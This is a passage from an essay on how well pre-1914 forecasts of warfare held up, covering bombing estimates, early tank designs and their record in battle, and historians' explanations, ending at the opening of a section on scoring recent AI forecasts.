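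After 1918 many people made the opposite error and expected too much of bombing. Great Aviation Quotes attributes to Foch a 1923 prediction that air attack might break a nation's morale so completely that its government would have to disarm. Each ton of bombs dropped on Britain in the First World War had killed or injured about 17 people on average, but the British Air Staff assumed 50 a ton, based largely on the 1917 London raids, and multiplied that by the tonnage they thought Germany could deliver. In 1937 an official estimate put the likely toll at 600,000 dead in the first sixty days. German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in the nearly six years of the Second World War.

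## Tanks: who foresaw an armoured vehicle that could cross trenches

Before 1914 at least four people described an armoured vehicle that could carry guns across trenches, and three of them offered designs to an army. The University of Houston's *Predicting Warcraft*, a November 2025 radio essay about an 1895 magazine article on future war, says that "no one saw tanks coming" and that tanks were decisive in the end. Both claims are common, and both are doubtful.

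### The land ironclads

*The Land Ironclads* (Wells, 1903), a story in the *Strand Magazine*, opens a month into a stalemate. An invading army of clerks, students and factory hands has dug in opposite the trenches of the defenders, hunters and stockmen who shoot and ride much better. A defending lieutenant remarks that this isn't war, "it's Bloch", and a war correspondent plans an article called "Is War Played Out?"

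In H. G. Wells's 1903 story "The Land Ironclads", searchlights dazzle the defenders half an hour before dawn as fourteen huge machines crawl towards them on a front of about three miles. The leading machine stops at the edge of the first trench and shoots along it, then crosses it, which the riflemen behind were sure it could not do. The defending general has placed his guns to fight the enemy's guns, so many of them cannot hit anything in his own trenches. He has barely thirty minutes to invent a new way of fighting, and he fails. The machines head for the flank of each battery and shoot the gunners, while infantry on bicycles follow to collect prisoners. The army is beaten in two hours, and its guns have disabled only one machine.

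Each ironclad is 80 to 100 feet long, with sides about ten feet high. It usually moves at about six miles an hour and can at a pinch cross a thirty-foot trench. It runs on eight pairs of ten-foot wheels with thick, pivoting feet round their rims. These were pedrails, a real device that Bramah Diplock designed for farm use in 1899, according to Keller and Miller in *Commanding the Land Ironclads*. Each rifleman sits in a dark cabin and watches an image of the battlefield marked with crossed lines. He sets a pair of dividers to the apparent height of his target to get the range, turns a knob until the lines cover the man, and presses a button to fire.

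Wells understood that the machines had to stop bullets and cross trenches, that they worked best when used by surprise and in large numbers, and that infantry had to follow them. He also saw that artillery was the greatest threat to them.

His machine was far too big. It had a skirt of iron plate twelve inches thick, and two sides of that thickness, 80 feet long and ten feet high, would weigh about 340 tons. The first British tank weighed 28 tons in total, with armour about ten millimetres thick and a 105-horsepower engine. At the same ratio of power to weight, the ironclad's sides alone would have needed nearly 1,300 horsepower. Keller and Miller conclude that it would not have worked, and note that British experimenters gave up on an armoured pedrail vehicle in about 1915 because of its weight.

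Wells also made the crew too comfortable. His young engineers stay calm throughout and drink coffee beside their machine after the battle. In the first British tanks, steering and changing gear took four of the eight men, and the heat and exhaust fumes made many of the crew sick.

Two years earlier, in *Anticipations*, Wells had expected a land ironclad to fail, picturing "iron tortoises gallantly rushed by hidden men". The pedrail may have changed his mind, since the war correspondent in the story recognises it.

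H. G. Wells's 1903 story "The Land Ironclads" had little traceable effect on the real tank. Winston Churchill, who backed the British project as head of the navy, later wrote that Wells had imagined almost everything that could be imagined on the subject. But Ernest Swinton, the officer who proposed an armoured tracked vehicle to the British authorities in October 1914, said he had read the story when it came out and then forgotten it, and he got the idea from an American farm tractor.

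### Levavasseur's gun on tracks

In the same year as Wells's story, a French artillery captain named Léon René Levavasseur submitted a design for a self-propelled gun. (He was not the Léon Levavasseur who built aircraft engines.) It was a bulletproof steel box with an 80-horsepower petrol engine, and it carried a 75-millimetre gun, ammunition, a commander and three gunners.

The box ran on two "articulated wheels", each a loop of hinged blocks. The blocks' outer faces were curved so that the part of the loop on the ground was shaped like part of a wheel eight metres across. A wheel that size would spread the load and roll over gaps that a small one would drop into. The box travelled on rollers along the inside of the loop, and toothed wheels pulled the blocks round. Theatrum Belli's *Le char jusqu’à la fin de la Seconde Guerre mondiale*, which spells his name Levasseur, reports that he designed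 it to cross trenches 1.5 metres wide.

The artillery's technical committee studied the project for two years, and its president described the project to the war minister in a letter of 1 February 1905. On technical grounds, the committee objected that no cross-country vehicle had yet proved satisfactory, that hard objects could get into the mechanism and damage it, and that the crew could not steer the vehicle accurately. It also thought horses moved guns well enough. Its president added that the blocks would wear out the roads, which an 1852 law on haulage prohibited. Theatrum Belli points out that the law was really a decree, and that British gunners ignored it when they brought tracked tractors to France during the war.

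Levavasseur strengthened the mechanism and tried again in 1908, asking for 14,000 francs to build a mock-up. The army refused in a letter of 13 August, on the grounds that a British firm, Richard Hornsby & Sons, now sold a tractor with continuous tracks. Commandant Léonce Ferrus, who wrote the report rejecting the design, joined the work on a French tank, the Saint-Chamond, in 1916. Like Levavasseur's design, it carried a 75 mm gun in a steel box.

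The committee's technical objections were sound, though its objection about roads was trivial. But it had judged the machine as a substitute for horses, in line with the stated purpose of taking a field gun wherever a horse-drawn vehicle could go. Nobody seems to have asked whether the machine could help infantry take a trench, the problem that occupied French tactical writers in those years.

### Hornsby, Burstyn and de Mole

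The tractor that the French letter mentioned was no more successful with the British army. Hornsby showed it to officers in 1907 and 1908, and although it crossed soft ground that stopped wheeled vehicles, the army bought only a few, for hauling. Major Donohue, an officer on the army's transport committee, suggested that Hornsby's engineer, David Roberts, build an armoured version carrying its own gun. Roberts, who had already spent years on army trials with little success, did not take up the idea. Hornsby sold its track patents to the American Holt company shortly before the war, and in 1914–15 British gunners had to import Holt's tractors.

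Gunther Burstyn, an Austro-Hungarian lieutenant, designed a "motor gun" in 1911 with tracks, armour and a small gun in a rotating turret. Hinged arms with rollers at the front and back were meant to help it cross trenches. The army's technical committee rejected the design in 1912, according to Austria-Forum's *Panzerwagen*. Museumsfernsehen's *The Burstyn Tank*, a page about a film from Vienna's military museum, says the authorities regarded it as a technical toy.

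Angetter and Angetter (2008), in *Gunther Burstyn (1879-1945)*, blame both the army's failings and the state's lack of money. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Automobile Industry Austria-Hungary*, the war department obtained lorries by subsidising private owners, who had to keep them in perfect order for five years and hand them over if the army needed them. The army could not afford its own lorries, so it was unlikely to pay for an experimental fighting vehicle.

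The British probably did not use Burstyn's patent, although Austria-Forum claims that they did a few years later. Their tank came out of work on tractors and had no turret, the most original part of his design.

Lancelot de Mole, an Australian engineer, sent the British War Office drawings of an armoured tracked vehicle in 1912. The driver would steer by bending the tracks into a curve. The War Office turned the design down in 1913, and the men who designed the British tank in 1915 did not know about it. In 1919 a royal commission on awards to inventors found that de Mole's design had anticipated the tank of 1916 and was better in some respects. The commission could not give him an award because he could not show that his invention had led to the one the army used. It thought the War Office had set the design aside because there had been no occasion to use it.

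### Engines, tracks and urgency

The inventors of 1903–12 lacked a strong engine, reliable tracks and a customer with an urgent problem. The lack of a customer was the main obstacle to getting a tank built. Petrol engines of about 80 horsepower already existed in 1903, and the first British tank used a 105-horsepower engine that its makers had been putting in heavy tractors.

Tracks were harder to get right. The first British prototype, in the summer of 1915, used tracks from a Chicago tractor company, and they sagged away from their wheels whenever the vehicle crossed a trench. William Tritton, who ran the factory, solved this in September with a track of pressed steel plates that gripped the frame. The navy had set up its Landship Committee in February 1915, and tanks went into battle in September 1916. In France, American tractors used by British gunners had helped convince Colonel Estienne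 that an armoured version would be easy to make. French progress was similar at first. Musée du Génie's *Evolution de l’armée de terre durant la Première Guerre mondiale* dates the stated need to the end of 1914 and the first showing of a prototype to June 1915, but French tanks did not fight until April 1917.

So an army that had wanted a slow, unreliable tank in 1908 could probably have had one by 1914, but a fast one was not yet possible. Showalter blames the engines, which were too weak both to restore movement and to carry enough armour. The tracks and their drive also limited speed. Theatrum Belli notes that in 1922 the British firm Vickers reached 26 kilometres an hour with an improved track and drive, using no more power per tonne than a 1919 tank that went slower than 10.

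Echevarria also attributes the lack of new means of movement to the staffs' trust in superior fire and the spending that followed from it. He borrows the term "hedging" from a modern planning method, where it means an action that limits the damage if an assumption proves wrong. Vehicles that could carry an attack forward if fire failed to would have been such a hedge, but they had to compete with artillery for the same money.

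Echevarria's point about budgets explains well why no army built tracked vehicles in quantity, but not why the French refused to build even a mock-up. Levavasseur wanted about a fortieth of what the War Ministry had given Ader for a flying machine, so money cannot have been the obstacle at that stage. Echevarria's point about assumptions is stronger, because officers who expected gunfire to open the way had no reason to look for another method.

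### Flers, Cambrai and Amiens

The British first used tanks on 15 September 1916, near the village of Flers, during the battle of the Somme. Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections*, gives the total as 49 and says that only three were working the next day. More than a dozen never reached their starting points. A few drove up to trenches and shot along them, as Wells had imagined, and the infantry took Flers.

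At Cambrai on 20 November 1917 the British had 378 fighting tanks. The German trenches there were too wide for a tank to cross, so the tanks carried bundles of brushwood to drop into them. The tanks flattened the barbed wire, and the infantry followed them for up to four miles. By evening 179 tanks were out of action, of which 65 had been hit by shells, 71 had broken down and 43 were stuck. German counter-attacks then recovered most of the lost ground.

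Amiens, on 8 August 1918, was the biggest British tank attack of the war.

| Battle | Fighting tanks on the first day | Tanks still able to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Flers, September 1916 | 49 allotted | 3 on the second day |
| Cambrai, November 1917 | 378 | About 200 by the first evening |
| Amiens, August 1918 | 414 | 145 on the second day, 85 on the third, 38 on the fourth, 6 on the fifth |

Wells's fictional army loses one machine in fourteen, and breakdowns and mud hardly trouble its ironclads. At Cambrai the British lost nearly half their tanks in a day, most of them to breakdowns and mud. At Amiens the Allies advanced up to eight miles on the first day and much less on each day after it. The number of working tanks fell almost as fast as the advance slowed, although tired infantry and German reinforcements also held it back.

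### How much tanks did to end the stalemate

Keller and Miller think some historians underrate the tank. Drawing on a lecture by the historian Richard Holmes, they argue that tanks could always break into a trench system in 1916–18, though often with heavy losses, and that the prospect of huge American tank fleets in 1919 probably helped persuade the Germans to seek an armistice. On 2 October 1918 an officer from German army headquarters told the party leaders in Berlin that tanks were one of two decisive reasons for asking for terms, along with the lack of reserves. But the German command had a motive to say this, since blaming a new enemy machine was more comfortable than blaming its own failed offensives. It had also built only about twenty tanks.

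"Always" is too strong, because the tanks at Flers were too few and too unreliable to do this across the whole front. But tanks did help attackers achieve surprise. They could crush in minutes the wire that artillery had needed days to cut, so the gunners at Cambrai could stay silent until the attack began.

Devereaux argues that tanks could not have ended the stalemate because, like infantry, they could not outrun the defender's trains. The British Mark V of 1918 had a top speed of five miles an hour and a range of 45 miles, or nine hours' driving at that speed. The French Renault, the most advanced tank of the war, had a top speed of 4.3 miles an hour and a range of 37 miles. He doubts that any amount of money could have produced a tank capable of a breakthrough by 1918. Showalter treats the tank as part of a team in which artillery protected the flanks and silenced enemy batteries, aircraft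 scouted and attacked, and tanks and infantry helped each other advance.

The fighting in 1918 supports this second view. In March the Germans advanced about forty miles with a handful of tanks. On 4 November three British armies with fewer than fifty tanks between them attacked along the river Sambre and drove the Germans back. Tanks saved many infantrymen's lives and made the first day of an attack more successful, but armies could attack well without them if they used the new artillery methods.

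| Part | Forecast | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An armoured vehicle will cross trenches under rifle fire (Wells, Levavasseur, Burstyn, de Mole) | British tanks did so in September 1916 | Right |
| Capability | It will be fast and reliable enough to round up a beaten army (Wells) | Most tanks were out of action within two days | Wrong |
| Quantity | Fourteen machines can defeat an army (Wells) | More than 400 at Amiens did not end the war | Wrong |
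| Effect on battle | Machines with infantry behind them can open a trench system (Wells) | They did at Cambrai and Amiens, with artillery | Right |
| Capability | Tracked vehicles are unreliable and hard to steer (French artillery committee, 1905) | Still true in 1918 | Right |
| Quantity | Horses will do, so the army needs no such vehicle (the same committee) | Horses still pulled most field guns, but France built thousands of tanks | Right for moving guns, wrong for attacking trenches |

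Wells gave no date for his ironclads, so his timing cannot be judged. After the first tanks went into action, he wrote that they had removed the last technical obstacles to a decisive victory, but victory took two more years. By 1927 he thought a mass tank attack as outdated as a cavalry charge. Devereaux gives the German Panzer II, a light tank of the 1930s, a top speed of 24.5 miles an hour and a range of about 100 miles. In May 1940 German divisions equipped with tanks like it broke through the French front and reached the Channel in ten days.

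## Why the forecasts failed: the historians' explanations

The French army's refusal to pay for a mock-up of Levavasseur's armoured gun looks foolish now, and historians long blamed most of the pre-war errors on foolish generals. Later historians have blamed the armies' interests or the speed of change, and some argue that leaders saw what was coming and went ahead anyway. The difference matters because better information would have helped an officer who misunderstood the new weapons, but not one who understood them and had reasons to promise a quick victory.

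### An offensive that suited the armies

In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, the American political scientist Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans grew more confident in attack just as magazine rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways were strengthening the defence. He collected statements from soldiers and politicians across the continent. The British general Haking was certain that attackers would win, "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Émile Driant, an officer who wrote war novels as Capitaine Danrit, said in 1912 that wars would be short and that the first great battle would decide everything. Some Belgian officers even wanted their army to attack so that the great powers would not ignore it. Belgium was neutral and had a small army, so military fashion probably explains this idea better than strategy does.

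Van Evera thinks the belief also made war more likely. If attacking is easy, a state can gain much by mobilising a few days early and risks disaster by mobilising late, so governments in a crisis must act fast on poor information. He concludes that if Europe's leaders had understood the strength of the defence, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would in all likelihood have been a "minor and soon-forgotten disturbance".

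Jack Snyder, another American political scientist, tried to explain why armies believed in attack despite the evidence. In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, Snyder (1984) begins with the puzzle that weapons favouring the defender should have made Europe stable, yet the armies' plans to attack left every state afraid of invasion. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (Snyder, 1989), first published in 1984, he answers that doctrine may depend more on an army's needs as an organisation than on the weapons of the day. An army that attacks chooses the time and place, so its staff can write an exact timetable instead of preparing for whatever the enemy might do. It can also make a strong case for more men and money, and for politicians to leave war to the experts. Snyder finds this bias in France, Germany and Russia, even where the motive was self-defence.

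Snyder's argument relies on interests that armies always have, but their plans changed. Russia once intended to give up ground in Poland and finish mobilising behind fortresses further east, and it moved towards attack only after 1911–12. The French war plans of the 1890s began with defence. A constant interest cannot explain these changes by itself, so the argument also has to include some event that made the interest more pressing.

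Some historians of France traced the army's preference for all-out attack to the Dreyfus affair. The army had wrongly convicted a Jewish officer, Alfred Dreyfus, of treason in 1894, and the long scandal damaged its standing with republican politicians. In this account, professional officers promoted the all-out attack because that strategy required long-serving soldiers, while their political opponents wanted to rely on reservists and a defensive strategy. Douglas Porch rejects this account in his book on the French army, according to Bond's review, *The March To The Marne* (1982). Cosson's explanation, that officers wanted a simple way to train conscripts, fits Snyder's better than it first appears to, because the army had a real training problem and chose the solution that also protected its officers' authority.

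Allied strategy gave the French and Russians another reason to attack. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025), a survey of how people before 1914 pictured the coming war, argues that Joffre's offensives of August 1914 were meant to hold German troops in the west while Russia advanced in the east. If either ally had waited behind its defences, Germany could have concentrated against the other. This was a sound reason to attack early, but it does not justify the French infantry's tactics.

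Van Evera's evidence also consists largely of public statements. A general who tells his officers that the attack always wins may be trying to encourage them, and may privately be more pessimistic. Van Evera cites Foch's calculation about rifle bullets, but Foch also wrote that national wars would "absorb into the struggle all the resources of the nation", which is not a prediction of easy victory.

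### Class and habit

John Ellis gave the best-known version of the class explanation in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975). He thought that officers came largely from landed families that had stood apart from industrial life, and that they saw battle as a test of courage. A machine that let two or three men kill hundreds did not fit that view. The brigadier who made Edward Spears walk back to barracks for using his machine guns too well fits Ellis's description.

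Tim Travers, a historian of the British army, argued that the officers he studied knew fire had become much deadlier, and concluded that troops would need more courage to face it. Some declared that modern conditions had "enormously increased the value of moral quality". The inference was reasonable up to a point, since frightened men do stop advancing. But it turned every improvement in weapons into an argument for more spirit, so no new weapon could have changed these officers' minds.

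Echevarria answers the argument from class with figures on officers' origins.

| Army | Commoners among all or junior officers | Commoners among senior officers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | | 36% of division commanders, 20% of corps commanders |
| Britain, 1912 | 59% of all officers | 36% of those above major-general |
| France, 1899 | 89% of the lower ranks | 70% of major-generals and above |

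Echevarria uses the figures to show that the middle classes were entering the officer corps. They do not quite refute Ellis, because aristocrats still held most of the top posts in Germany and Britain. A comparison between countries is stronger evidence against him. If aristocratic attitudes had caused the errors, the French army, which had far fewer noble officers than the German, should have made the fewest. Instead it relied most on fighting spirit and had almost no modern howitzers, while Germany, where four in five corps commanders were noblemen, had the best heavy artillery. The French figures are rough, since some officers hid their noble origins and others invented them, but the difference between the two armies is large.

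Class feeling did affect the size of the German army. The War Ministry resisted the general staff's demands for more men because the ministry wanted the army to remain uniform and politically reliable. In 1912 Ludendorff, then head of the staff's mobilisation section, demanded 300,000 more recruits over two years, and his superiors soon sent him to command a regiment.

Historians who blame doctrinal inertia have to explain why the armies rewrote their manuals so often. Echevarria counts twice as many revisions in the last quarter of the nineteenth century as in the previous 75 years. The German army alone issued new field service regulations in 1887, 1900 and 1908 and new artillery regulations in 1907 and 1910. But many of the revisions were minor, and all the major armies continued to assume that superior fire would be enough to get an attack through.

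Inertia explains the numbers of weapons better than it explains tactical teaching. British tactics changed considerably between 1899 and 1914, but a battalion had two machine guns at both dates. An army could reprint a manual cheaply, while a third gun for every battalion required money, men and horses that others also wanted.

### More change than armies could absorb

Echevarria's own explanation is that technology changed too fast, across too many fields and too unevenly for anyone to keep up. Armies had to set up new offices to test inventions, often with no experience to guide them. Once they had picked a weapon, they still had to decide how many to buy, which units should have it and how to use it, while other reforms were under way. When the US Army was choosing a standard machine gun between 1901 and 1904, it had to wait for a new rifle, its ammunition, and tests of the equipment for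 carrying and storing the gun.

Manufacturers and salesmen made the evidence less reliable. The arms dealer Basil Zaharoff wrecked several European trials of Maxim's gun with lies, bribery and sabotage. Even an honest expert could miss the importance of his own work. The physicist James Joule built one of the first electromagnetic engines but did not see electricity's potential as a source of power.

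The wars of 1877–78, 1899–1902 and 1904–05 did not settle the matter either, in Echevarria's view. The armies differed in training, equipment, leadership and morale, and fought over different ground, so an observer could explain any result in several ways. His conclusions also depended on which fighting he had seen. RealClearHistory's *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth* (2022) says that Ian Hamilton came back from Manchuria convinced that determined infantry would always win, even against trenches. He had been with the First Army in the hills, where attacks went best, and had not seen the Japanese assaults on Port Arthur. Balck recommended the First Army's battles to German readers.

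Hamilton's limited view of the war explains his conclusion better than unconscious bias, which is RealClearHistory's explanation. Even so, his own official report had described a single machine gun helping to repel five attacks. RealClearHistory mentions that he had once commanded the School of Musketry, but that is odd evidence of a bias towards the bayonet, because the school pressed harder than any other part of the British army for more machine guns.

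In his essay "Men Against Fire", the historian Michael Howard also defended the soldiers against the charge that they had failed to foresee the effects of modern firepower. He thought they had understood from Manchuria that attacks would bring terrible losses, and had concluded that a nation must be ready to accept them. On his account, they could have misjudged what a victory was worth while correctly predicting the effects of the guns.

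The difficulty of forecasting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it should have led to mistakes in both directions. Some armies should have bought too many machine guns or stored more shells than they could use, and none did. This suggests that something pushed all of them the same way. It need not have been a faith in attack, since every finance ministry preferred the smaller order and every staff studied the same few wars.

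Some officers did read the evidence correctly. McMahon asked for more machine guns, Kuropatkin wanted one for every company, and Herr called for heavy artillery after returning from the Balkans. Echevarria explains well how an intelligent officer could be wrong, but not why the officers who were right lost the argument.

### How long they expected the war to last

Forecasts of the war's length are a good test of what leaders believed, because many leaders left statements about it and all left orders and budgets.

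In the 1970s the American historian Lancelot Farrar, working mainly on Germany, popularised the idea of a short-war illusion, the claim that leaders in 1914 commonly expected a war of weeks or months. Howard wrote that people generally foresaw a war no longer than the one between France and Prussia in 1870. That war reached an armistice after a little over six months, about as long as armies in 1914 thought their shells would last. The idea is still popular. *The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, argues that failing to prepare for a war of years made war more likely by creating the illusion that states could reach their goals with little sacrifice.

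Morgan-Owen's survey finds no consensus among the military or political leaders of any country that a war would be short. He thinks they were pessimistic on the whole, expected a major war to be costly and could not say how long it would last. He argues that even the phrase "over by Christmas" began as a reproach to British men who had not yet enlisted.

| Who | What they expected | What they did |
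|---|---|---|
| Moltke the Elder, 1890 | A war of seven years, perhaps thirty | Had already retired as German chief of staff |
| Schlieffen, 1905 | France beaten within weeks | Planned to march through Belgium and the Netherlands |
| Moltke the Younger, chief of staff from 1906 | A short war is improbable | Kept out of the Netherlands and asked for more shells |
| Bethmann Hollweg, German chancellor | A "brief storm" | Backed Austria-Hungary in July 1914 |
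| Some French and Russian officials | About four months if Britain joined in | Relied on Britain to cut off German trade |
| Kitchener, British war minister, 1914 | At least three years | Raised a mass army |
| British Admiralty, August 1914 | More than six months | Ordered warships due from mid-1915 |

Expectations of the war's length ranged from a few weeks to thirty years, which supports Morgan-Owen. His fullest evidence is from Britain, where the government, besides ordering the ships, insured merchant shipping against war risks, bought sugar to prevent shortages and took over millions of tons of commercial shipping. But it took these steps after the war had begun, when leaders were learning quickly. Britain also had the least to gain from a quick decision, because it had a small army on the continent and a large navy, whose pressure on the enemy's economy would take time to work.

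Germany is the harder case. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, Lieber (2007) argues, partly against Van Evera's school, that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", wanting to dominate Europe and knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the dispute in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who had led the Prussian army to victory in 1870, warned the German parliament in May 1890 that the next war could be long. He thought modern states had so many resources that they would not accept defeat after one lost battle. The First World War lasted a little over four years, which was shorter than he had predicted, but he was right about why it would be long. He was also arguing for a larger army, which gave him a motive to be alarming.

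His nephew, Moltke the Younger, took at least one precaution that only makes sense if he feared a long war. Schlieffen's route crossed the southern tip of the Netherlands. Moltke dropped that part of the plan because he wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral and serve as a "wind pipe" through which Germany could go on importing goods from overseas. Without the Dutch roads, the German right wing had to squeeze past Liège, so the army had to seize the fortress in the first days, before the Belgians were ready. Van Evera thinks the need to keep this attack secret is one reason foreign governments did not realise in July 1914 that German mobilisation meant war.

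Contrary to what Lieber suggests, the wind pipe does not show that Germany expected a long war. A government sure of one would have stored nitrates for explosives and arranged for private factories to make shells. Germany did neither on nearly the necessary scale, and it set up an office to ration raw materials only after the fighting had started, at the suggestion of the industrialist Walther Rathenau. 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* reports that German military leaders disagreed about whether the war could be short, and that Moltke was ultimately convinced it would be long. The orders and budgets suggest that he had not convinced the rest of the government.

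Some countries joined the war after seeing what it was like. Morgan-Owen points to the Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania, whose leaders almost certainly knew about trenches and machine guns when they entered. They could still misjudge how long the war would last. When Italy agreed in April 1915 to join, it asked Britain for a loan of at least £50 million, which by the following year Britain was spending on the war in less than two weeks.

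### A plan that needed the forecast to be wrong

A plan, unlike a forecast, can depend on something the planner thinks unlikely, as German planning for a war on two fronts did. The general staff planned for a quick victory. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, explains that this plan resulted from the recognition that Germany had to prevent a long war of attrition.

Schlieffen had good reason to think his 1905 plan might work. *The Ambivalence of Learning*, from the Hamburg Institute for Social Research, describes how he concluded that Germany could realistically win quickly only in the west. Russia had just lost to Japan and was too weak to help France. Within a few years the great powers were rearming and the opportunity had gone. Moltke altered the route but still planned to beat France first.

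Suppose the staff thought it had a 30 per cent chance of beating France quickly and almost no chance of winning a long war. Once a war had started, putting everything into a quick victory would have been the right choice, because preparing for a long war would only have reduced the chance of winning quickly. But those odds would have been a very bad reason to start a war, since they meant about a 70 per cent chance of losing it.

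German generals replied that Russia was rearming, so Germany might have a worse chance of winning a war in 1917 than in 1914. This argument holds only if war was coming anyway, and the generals who predicted war were among the people who could help bring it about.

The German historian Stig Förster, whose work Morgan-Owen summarises, gives a darker motive. Officers owed their high position in German society to their claim that they could deliver victory, and admitting that they could not win a great war would have undermined that claim. In this account, officers had the interests that Snyder describes but not the illusion that Van Evera describes. Förster's account is the most convincing way to combine the explanations for Germany, because an army can promise a quick victory out of self-interest whether or not it believes the promise.

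The plan probably also misled people who did not know about the doubts behind it. Bethmann Hollweg, a civilian, relied on the soldiers' plan, which described a campaign of weeks. Civilians decided to go to war in Germany, Britain and France, and Morgan-Owen notes that politicians either accepted the soldiers' logic or could not challenge it. Calling the quick victory the German staff planned a failed forecast is therefore only half fair. Moltke's own forecast was fairly good, but he did not act on most of it.

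Germany repeated the mistake later in the war. In December 1916 the head of its naval staff, Admiral Holtzendorff, calculated that unrestricted submarine attacks would force Britain to make peace within about five months. Germany's leaders knew the attacks would probably bring in the United States, but accepted the risk because the plan required Britain to give in first.

### Four bad habits

Motives do not explain every error. Forecasters with very different aims also reasoned badly in similar ways.

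Bloch extrapolated from one weapon, the rifle, and predicted calibres that no army adopted, while artillery went on to do most of the killing. Schake reports the same fault in later forecasters, who extend current trends in a straight line, and quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's remark that projections are "about the present as much as about the future".

German diplomats treated British policy as fixed, although Britain was changing it in response to German shipbuilding. In February 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, forecast that Britain would stay out of a European war because it would fear the German fleet. "We have not built our fleet in vain," he wrote. But the fleet was one of the main reasons Britain had moved closer to France.

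Richard Gatling, the American inventor of a hand-cranked machine gun, foresaw the weapon but not how many of them armies would want. He told the US Army that two of his guns, at $1,500 each, could replace an infantry regiment that cost more than $150,000 a year. By his figures, the army would get the same firepower for a fiftieth of the price. He assumed that armies would not fire more when firing became cheaper, but they wanted more guns, more ammunition and more soldiers. By the end of 1918, the British army alone had received almost a quarter of a million machine guns.

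Armand Fallières, the French president, reasoned from national character when he announced that "the offensive alone is suited to the temperament of French soldiers". The French army tolerated some indiscipline because it thought its men were naturally quick and independent. The German army drilled its men hard because it thought they lacked these qualities. The British general Knox thought that Britons would never accept a defensive role. The three armies described different national characters but all found them suited to attacking, so the descriptions cannot have had much influence on the conclusion.

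The same habit distorted the lessons Europeans drew from Manchuria. Many credited Japan's victories to a special Japanese spirit, although HistoryNet argues that virtually every one of them involved heavier losses than necessary. Officers who attributed the capture of 203 Metre Hill to spirit had less reason to consider the role of the siege howitzers.

### Professionals and amateurs

Echevarria, in *Imagining Future War* (2007), compared soldiers' forecasts with those of educated civilians. He found that soldiers were particularly good at predicting warfare in the near future, because they discussed it as a set of tactical problems to solve, but much worse at predicting the long term. Civilians had no such problems to solve, so they could imagine the distant future more freely, and were sometimes remarkably accurate.

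The soldiers' work on the deadly zone and open order supports this. But shell use in September 1914 was also part of the immediate future, and the professionals, though good at describing an attack, were poor at estimating what it would use up.

Their habit of looking for solutions also had a drawback. In his 1998 article, Echevarria writes that soldiers regarded a war without decisive victory as a failure either of arms or of generalship, and could accept neither. A staff officer who concluded that nobody could cross the deadly zone still had to find a way across, while Bloch could simply publish that conclusion. This helps explain why the staffs read the same evidence as Bloch and nearly always came up with a way to attack.

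The words "at times" are an important qualification to the praise of the amateurs, because with hundreds of stories in print, some were bound to look prophetic. Echevarria had been harder on the civilians in 1998, calling many of their ideas questionable or even dangerous. But part of his case against H. G. Wells rested on the common misreading of Wells's 1950 date for the aeroplane.

### How well later forecasters have done

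Military forecasting has a better record in one modern study. Kott and Perconti had US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts for 2020 and report an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Sixty-six of the forecasts, or 81 per cent, were at least half right. The scientists gave 637 marks, four to ten per forecast. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, and gave more weight to the judges who knew the field best.

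They compare their result with earlier work by Fye and colleagues, Parente and Anderson-Parente, and Albright. The scores vary widely, partly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Forecast period | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The event came close to the stated year | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | Each of 18 developments in mental health care happened, or did not, as forecast | 72% |
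| Albright | 33 years | The technology had arrived by 2000 | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

Under Fye's rule, forecasts lose credit for being too early or too late, while Kott and Perconti counted a forecast for 2020 as right even if the weapon had appeared in 2005. The difference between 14 and 76 per cent is therefore weak evidence of who forecast better. Random guessing would also have got about half of Parente and Anderson-Parente's 18 developments right.

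Kott and Perconti found that accuracy varied widely between kinds of technology. Forecasts about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons for hitting targets in plain sight had the lowest average, 0.50, partly because some of them contradicted each other. One forecaster wrote that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, while others wrote that an aircraft's laser would destroy enemy aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way. In such pairs, one forecast is usually right and the other wrong, so their average is close to a half. Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

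Kott and Perconti's scoring was harsh in two ways. They removed the forecasts' caveats, so a prediction that something might happen could be marked wrong if it didn't, and they published in 2018, so a system that appeared in 2019 counted as a miss. It was generous in leaving out vague statements and all questions of strategy. Both men held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory and had an interest in showing that long-term forecasts can guide research spending.

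The historians acknowledge that their most serious omission is the technologies that arrived though nobody on their list had forecast them. They consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction, because a country may first meet the weapon in an enemy's hands, as the German army met the tank in September 1916. No general staff had predicted before 1914 that tanks would appear, or that they would not, so a score based only on the staffs' own statements would not count the tank against them.

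## How recent forecasts of AI have fared

Recent forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are easier to mark than most pre-1914 forecasts because many give a number and a date and can be checked within a few years. Capability forecasts usually predict a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Quantity forecasts cover how much AI companies will earn and how much work people will do with AI, and consequence forecasts cover jobs, economic growth and public opinion. The marks are the same as for the rifle and the tank, plus "not yet due" for forecasts whose date is still ahead.

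### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts made since early 2025 with events up to October 2026. In March 2025 he had argued that AI had a significant chance of matching human abilities in general by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He therefore had a motive to find that progress had been fast, though he also published the forecasts he got wrong.

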